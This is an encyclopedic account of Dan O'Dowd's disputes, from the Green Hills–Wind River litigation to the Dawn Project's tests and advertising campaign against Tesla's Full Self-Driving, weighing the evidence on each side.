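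The campaign against Linux began in 2004, a year before the lawsuit that some accounts say led to it. These accounts trace the campaign to a quarrel with Wind River, which made VxWorks, then a leading real-time operating system. They say that the two companies parted after the 2005 lawsuit, Wind River then embraced Linux, and Green Hills began to attack Linux.

Green Hills and Wind River had signed a 99-year cooperation agreement in October 1992. Wind River supplied VxWorks to Green Hills, which adapted MULTI to it for shared customers, including the developers of software for the F/A-18 and F-15 fighters. Wind River had criticized Linux, but in October 2003 it announced tools for Linux developers (Brockmeier, *Wind River's change of heart*, 2003). On 23 February 2004 it said it would offer a version of Linux alongside VxWorks (LinuxDevices, *Wind River partners with Red Hat on embedded Linux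 distro/support*, 2004). O'Dowd said that he could not understand the decision and that Green Hills would never do the same.

O'Dowd says Wind River also stopped supplying VxWorks updates in early 2004. Wind River's *Form 10-Q*, a quarterly report to investors, records that it sued Green Hills for breach of the agreement on 7 June. That was three weeks after the last white paper, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the campaign. The withheld updates and Wind River's move to Linux may have contributed, since both probably came before the April speech. But if O'Dowd had mainly wanted to hurt Wind River, he probably would not have recommended one of its products that same month.

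Green Hills filed its own suit in federal court on 18 January 2005. Green Hills Software (2005) accused Wind River of an illegal plan to monopolize the market for VxWorks development tools, and O'Dowd complained that the name of Wind River's new debugger, "Multi-X", exploited the reputation of Green Hills' MULTI. In April the court denied both Wind River's request to dismiss the case and Green Hills' request for an immediate order against Wind River.

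The companies settled on 20 June 2005 without any payment. Green Hills Software's *Wind River and Green Hills Announce Settlement* (2005) states that Wind River would supply VxWorks as object code, which is compiled and excludes the source, on terms similar to its other partners'. MULTI became available to VxWorks users again in September. In Electronicstalk's *Optimisation solution returns to VxWorks* (2005), O'Dowd said that Wind River had agreed to honour the original agreement. The joint announcement did not mention that agreement, but the companies clearly resumed cooperating, so it is misleading to say that the lawsuit ended their cooperation.

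### Connected cars and the duty to refuse

By 2017 O'Dowd was giving similar warnings about internet-connected cars, which he called "weapons of mass destruction". He told ENGenious that researchers had used internet connections to take control of the brakes, throttle and steering of several popular models. Millions of identical cars run the same code, so a bug in one is in all of them. He said a hacker could make them all accelerate to 100 miles per hour and steer into oncoming traffic, causing millions of collisions within minutes.

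An attacker who exploits a software bug shared by many cars can choose when to strike and hit every reachable car at once. By contrast, a mechanical defect that made one car in a million crash on any given day would cause about five crashes a day in a fleet of 5 million, giving the manufacturer time to notice the pattern and recall the cars.

O'Dowd's numbers are an extreme case. Most cars are parked at any moment. If 5 percent of those 5 million cars were on the road, the attacker could crash at most 250,000 in the first few minutes. The attacker would also have to reach them all before the manufacturer could react, which is harder than taking over a few cars in a demonstration. Still, crashing even a small fraction of that total would be a catastrophe, and the basic point about identical software is correct.

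Because of this danger, he argued that engineers should refuse to connect a device to the internet if it could kill people and they could not make it safe, even if they lost their jobs. He said engineers have power because companies cannot build a product until someone designs it. He wanted them to judge each device separately. A connected home might be convenient, for example, but he did not think that justified connecting the stove if a hacker could use it to cause an explosion.

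O'Dowd traced this view to a course on engineering ethics at Caltech. As he remembered it, the course taught that an engineer may design a low-quality product but must refuse to design one that endangers humanity. He added that refusing may not be enough, and that an engineer who sees a catastrophe coming should at some point "become the whistleblower" and win support from others. He also complained that software faced none of the strict safeguards that govern nuclear weapons, infectious diseases and deadly chemicals.

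The rule is hard to apply because engineers can disagree about when a product is safe enough. O'Dowd's company sells software for connected cars and for bombers, and he could defend both by saying that INTEGRITY makes them safer. An engineer at a carmaker might say the same of a different design. O'Dowd's rule covers what engineers should do once they have judged a product to be dangerous, but they still need a standard for that judgement. In 2004 he had proposed using DO-178B and the Common Criteria.

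He reused several of these ideas in his campaign against Tesla from 2021. He again asked for a ban, and he again bypassed the engineers and managers responsible and appealed to the public. His newspaper advertisement against FSD also considered the effect of one program's faults across a whole fleet, claiming that FSD would kill millions if it drove every car. This time he was warning about the software's own mistakes rather than hackers. He had issued his 2004 warnings through Green Hills, in press releases that openly promoted INTEGRITY, but he created a separate organisation, the Dawn Project, for the Tesla campaign.

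## The Dawn Project and the campaign against Tesla's Full Self-Driving

FSD steers, accelerates and brakes on highways and city streets, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Despite its name, it is a driver assistance system, rated Level 2 on the car industry's scale of automation. For years every Tesla came with Autopilot, a simpler system that matches the speed of the traffic ahead and helps steer within marked lanes, according to InsideEVs. FSD costs extra, and its price had reached $15,000 by early 2023.

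O'Dowd thinks this arrangement is too demanding for drivers. In TechFinitive's *Meet Dan O'Dowd, Elon Musk's least favourite billionaire*, he said that when FSD cannot handle a situation, it hands over control and leaves the driver "one second to figure out what to do". An attentive driver may notice trouble earlier and step in, but someone who has watched the software drive well for weeks has less reason to stay attentive.

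### From Tesla owner to critic

O'Dowd bought two Roadsters, Tesla's first model, and has driven only Teslas since 2010. Early in 2025 he told Jacobsen, in *Dan O'Dowd on Lies, a Hitler Salute*, that his doubts went back to a 2016 promise by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that a Tesla would drive itself from Musk's house in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York and then park. The demonstration never took place. As O'Dowd remembers it, Musk first gave a date six months away, then postponed the trip, and finally stopped answering questions about it.

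O'Dowd did not campaign against Tesla at that point. Tesla released FSD to selected owners in October 2020 as a "beta", or unfinished version, and some of them posted videos of their drives. A colleague told O'Dowd about the videos, probably in 2021, and in them he saw cars run red lights and brake in the middle of the road. At first he reasoned that every system in development has bugs, so he asked his staff to count them.

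For the *Tesla Full Self-Driving Safety Analysis* (2022), the Dawn Project's staff chose 21 YouTube videos, avoiding those with strongly positive or negative titles, and marked the driving by the criteria of California's driving test. In the 15 videos of version 10, which Tesla released in September 2021, they counted 34 critical errors in 4 hours and 51 minutes, or one every 8 minutes and 34 seconds. A learner who makes a single critical error, such as disobeying a traffic sign, fails the test. The staff also counted eight likely collisions, in which the car would almost certainly have hit something if the driver had not intervened.

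O'Dowd has often repeated the figure of one failure every eight minutes. No trained examiner marked the test, and nobody marked human drivers the same way, although many experienced drivers would probably fail it too. The figure also applies to only one version of the software. Version 8, from nine months earlier, had made a critical error every four minutes.

The likely collisions are stronger evidence. Even if the staff misjudged seven of the eight, that would still leave one collision in almost five hours. Human drivers go an estimated 16,100 hours between crashes, according to the analysis. FSD in 2021 was therefore far from ready to drive without supervision.

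The analysis also forecast that FSD would match human drivers in about eight years, around 2030, if likely collisions kept falling by 58 percent every nine months. Two versions are too few to support such a long forecast. O'Dowd was less optimistic in 2026, when he told TechFinitive that Tesla's team "can never make it right".

### The public launch and the Senate campaign

O'Dowd founded the Dawn Project in 2021 and introduced it to the public in January 2022 with a full-page advertisement in the New York Times. The advertisement called FSD "the worst software ever sold by a Fortune 500 company". The group's broader stated aim was to keep unsafe software out of any safety-critical system that hackers might attack. By November 2022 the Washington Post was calling O'Dowd's effort against FSD a multimillion-dollar campaign.

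According to *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* (Hetzner, 2022), the Dawn Project claimed that millions of people would die every day if FSD drove unsupervised. The video analysis could not establish this because it counted likely collisions but did not estimate how many would be fatal.

On 19 April 2022 O'Dowd announced that he was running for the US Senate in California as a Democrat. *California Tech Mogul Launches Senate Run to Destroy Tesla* (The Truth About Cars, 2022) printed his launch statement, in which he promised "to make computers safe for humanity", beginning with FSD. He told Business Insider that he wanted politicians to see "that there's an issue here that gets votes".

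He had other reasons to run. People familiar with his plans said in Politico's *He wants to destroy Elon Musk* that he did not want to unseat Alex Padilla, the Democratic incumbent. As a candidate, he could buy television time at the lowest rate, stations would be more likely to accept his advertisements, and his attacks on Tesla would have stronger free-speech protection. Bangor Daily News (2022) reported that the advertisements also ran in Maine and did not say he was a candidate for federal office. Viewers there could not vote for him, so publicity was clearly a large part of the purpose.

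O'Dowd reserved nearly $650,000 of airtime before the launch. Business Insider then described a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign reaching 36 states. Neither figure is a final total for his spending.

Padilla held the seat by appointment, so Californians voted twice on 7 June, once for the last weeks of the current term and once for the next six years. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote Summary Pages* (2022) lists O'Dowd tenth in the primary for the full term, with 74,916 votes (1.1 percent), and sixth for the unexpired term, where he had fewer opponents, with 191,531 votes (2.8 percent). Accounts that give only tenth place omit his better result, but the FSD issue won few votes in either contest.

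### The 2022 mannequin test

Two weeks after the primary, on 21 June, the Dawn Project tested a Tesla Model 3 at Willow Springs International Raceway in Rosamond, California. A professional test driver, Art Haynie, sent the car towards a stationary, child-sized mannequin. The group's video, released in August, shows the car hitting the mannequin three times. O'Dowd wrote on Twitter that Teslas on FSD would "indiscriminately mow down children".

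Critics doubted that FSD had been on. *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* (Stumpf, 2022) reports that published shots of the car's screen showed no Autopilot icon and a grey line for the planned path, and that the speed differed from the one in the group's instructions for repeating the test. The car-news site Electrek concluded that Haynie had never engaged FSD, and Musk called the film a "scam video".

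The Dawn Project then published unedited footage from inside the car, which appeared to show FSD engaged, and Haynie signed a sworn statement that it was. When Tesla owners tried the test themselves, some of their cars avoided the mannequin and others hit it. On this evidence, FSD was probably on, and the group caused much of the dispute by editing its first video badly. But the owners' mixed results do not support the word "indiscriminately".

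On 11 August, Tesla's lawyers demanded in a cease-and-desist letter that the group remove the video. They wrote that the tests "misuse and misrepresent the capabilities of Tesla's technology". O'Dowd refused. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California billionaire ramps up attack on Elon Musk's Tesla*, he replied that the group had published its method, its results and notarized statements from the participants.

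The group's next test, in October 2022, addressed some of the objections. Testers pulled a mannequin across a public road in Goleta, California, with a 55 mph speed limit, to imitate a child crossing. The Dawn Project said that the driver showed the camera on every run that FSD was engaged, and that the car repeatedly ran the mannequin down.

### Eight runs past a school bus

On 12 June 2025, ten days before Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, the Dawn Project staged a test there with two protest groups, Tesla Takedown and ResistAustin. The Austin Chronicle reported that Arthur Maltin, the project's coordinator, borrowed a Model Y from Tesla on a 48-hour test drive and rented a school bus. He sat in the car's driver's seat without touching the wheel or the brake. The car ran FSD version 13.2.9, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Tesla robotaxi*, so the test used the software sold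 to owners, which may differ from that in the robotaxis.

The bus stood in the opposite lane, a few hundred yards ahead of the car. According to Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?*, the car began accelerating to 25 mph, the bus driver switched on the flashing red lights and extended the stop arm, and a volunteer put a child-sized mannequin in the car's path. In all eight runs, the car passed the bus and hit the mannequin.

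Accounts differ on whether the car braked. The Dawn Project (2026) later said that the software did not brake in any of the runs. InsideEVs reported that the car was traveling at about 20 mph and braked to a full stop, but too late. The Austin Chronicle's reporter saw the car pause for a few seconds after each collision and then drive over the mannequin again.

FSD's more serious failure was not stopping for the bus, as the law required, before it reached the child mannequin. At 25 mph, even 100 yards gives a driver eight seconds to see the flashing lights. Some critics objected that a human could not have stopped in time either. They may be right about the mannequin, because an alert driver at 20 mph needs about 60 feet to react and stop, so almost anyone would hit a child who stepped out 30 feet ahead.

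Eight identical failures are good evidence that this version of FSD could not handle this situation. They do not give a crash rate, which depends on three quantities:

crashes per mile = (how often the situation arises per mile) × (chance that the software fails) × (chance that the driver fails to intervene)

The test measured only the second quantity, because Maltin deliberately did not intervene. Suppose a car meets a child stepping out beside a stopped bus once in a million miles, FSD always fails, and drivers intervene nine times out of ten. The car would then have one such crash in 10 million miles. A robotaxi with no supervising driver would have one in a million miles, ten times as many.

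The Dawn Project said the test recreated a 2023 crash in North Carolina, in which a Tesla badly injured a child who had just got off a school bus. O'Dowd told Jacobsen the car was on FSD, but gave no evidence. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that the driver was allegedly using Autopilot. The crash is therefore a poor example of FSD's failings, although it shows why a car should recognise a school bus.

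### Super Bowl advertisements

In February 2023, O'Dowd ran a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement that showed a Tesla passing a stopped school bus. He paid about $600,000 to air it in Washington and several other cities, mostly state capitals, where lawmakers might see it. A national slot cost at least $6 million. Musk wrote that the advertisement would "greatly increase public awareness that a Tesla can drive itself".

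Three days later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, announced that Tesla would recall 362,758 cars with FSD and fix them with a software update. O'Dowd said that Tesla had finally acknowledged the flaws his group had found. But Hetzner (2023), in *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech*, pointed out that NHTSA's findings were much narrower. The agency called the cars unsafe around intersections and described problems in "specific and rare circumstances". Its investigation had begun in August 2021, before the Dawn Project's public launch, so the advertisement can hardly have caused the recall.

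A second Super Bowl advertisement, in February 2024, called for a boycott of Tesla and showed the seal of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The next day NTSB (2024) said it had not authorized the use of its seal and did not endorse the Dawn Project's work, and asked the group to stop using it.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

Tesla's supporters accused O'Dowd of acting for rival carmakers as soon as the first advertisement appeared. Journalists have described his commercial position differently. Politico wrote that Green Hills makes software that competes with Tesla's, and Stumpf called the company a competitor in autonomous vehicles. Hetzner called O'Dowd a supplier to the car industry.

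Hetzner's description is the accurate one, because Green Hills sells to suppliers of Tesla's competitors, such as BMW, but has no product that competes with FSD. O'Dowd replied to the charge in Business Insider, saying that Green Hills writes no self-driving software and has no money at stake in FSD. This answers the claim that he is a direct competitor, but the carmakers those suppliers sell to could still gain if Tesla lost sales. Green Hills could also gain if regulators demanded more rigorous software from every carmaker.

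These interests are real but indirect, and O'Dowd should have mentioned them when he launched the campaign. They are not evidence that a carmaker paid for it, and they are irrelevant to whether a Tesla stopped for a bus.

### Crash counts and federal action

In April 2026 the Dawn Project told Congress that Tesla's self-driving technology had been involved in 3,069 crashes and 59 deaths in the United States since 2021. Later that year TechFinitive reported the group's count as 3,384 accidents and 60 deaths, and said faulty code had caused them.

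The data do not support that last claim. The group takes its figures from reports that carmakers must send to NHTSA when a crash involves a Level 2 system. These reports cover Autopilot as well as FSD, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Tesla redacts almost everything in its reports, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) could establish that driver assistance was on when a Tesla crossed a highway median in New Jersey and killed a man, but could not tell which system it was because of the redactions.

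According to testimony to the Oregon Legislature, 65 deaths had been reported by October 2025 in crashes involving versions of Autopilot, and NHTSA's defect investigators had tied two of them to FSD. The true number for FSD may be higher, since Tesla withholds the details. But O'Dowd had no basis for telling Jacobsen that FSD had killed more people than the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tanks, because he was counting Autopilot deaths too.

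The federal figures also omit the miles driven, as *Government data shows increase in Tesla's autonomous car collisions* notes, so they cannot show whether FSD is safer or more dangerous than a human driver. Tesla publishes its own favourable comparisons, and its *Article 39* reports more than 230,000 tests at traffic lights, crosswalks and similar places in six European cities, with no safety-critical events. Like O'Dowd, Tesla chose its own tests. The results are also for FSD (Supervised), so they do not show that the software could drive safely without a supervising driver.

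By 2026 the Dawn Project was asking for specific rules as well as an end to Tesla's use of public roads for testing. It wanted carmakers to register where and in what conditions their software can drive safely, and to report crashes immediately. It also wanted Congress to close what it calls the Level 2 loophole, which lets Tesla avoid most rules for autonomous vehicles while advertising a car that drives itself. This complaint has some official support, since a California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and FSD broke the state's false advertising laws, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). Tesla was still arguing that the state's new rules for autonomous vehicles should not cover its Level 2 cars.

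NHTSA has not banned FSD. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes, errors O'Dowd had also seen in the owners' videos. By September 2026 the agency was also investigating whether Tesla had put the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, on the road in Austin without meeting federal safety standards or obtaining an exemption, according to Techdirt's *full self driving*.

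### Waymo, AI companies and the power grid

O'Dowd does not oppose all self-driving cars. He praises Waymo, Google's sister company, whose robotaxis carry passengers without a driver. He told TechFinitive that Waymo uses five laser sensors and 19 cameras, so that if one fails, another can compensate, and that it tested for years with professional drivers. Tesla, by contrast, tests unfinished software with its customers.

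In early 2025 O'Dowd said that nobody had been hurt in Waymo's rides. By 2026 his claim was more careful. He said Waymo's cars "aren't perfect" but cut accidents by 80 percent, according to independent analysis. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. O'Dowd's acceptance of Waymo means that he accepts self-driving cars whose software sometimes fails, provided they crash much less often than human drivers do.

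O'Dowd has also attacked the wider AI industry. In full-page newspaper advertisements in 2024, the Dawn Project asked whether AI was a "Magnificent Scam" by seven large technology companies, including Alphabet, Waymo's parent. Argophilia reported that the group accused the companies of misleading investors with promises about defective systems. flyingpenguin's *Dawn Project Calls Out Big Tech for AI Snake Oil* quoted one of the group's examples, that OpenAI's model could not correctly list the US states ending in "y", though this does not show what later models can do.

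The same advertisements warned about the power grid and water systems, which O'Dowd says run on commercial software that hackers can easily break into. On a podcast he said that a long power failure could cause mass starvation. According to TWiT, he blamed utilities for avoiding the cost of better software and doing only what regulators require. The Dawn Project wants the government to hold this infrastructure to the software security standards of nuclear systems. Green Hills has a more direct commercial interest here than in the Tesla campaign, because it is one of the few companies that sell operating systems built to such standards.
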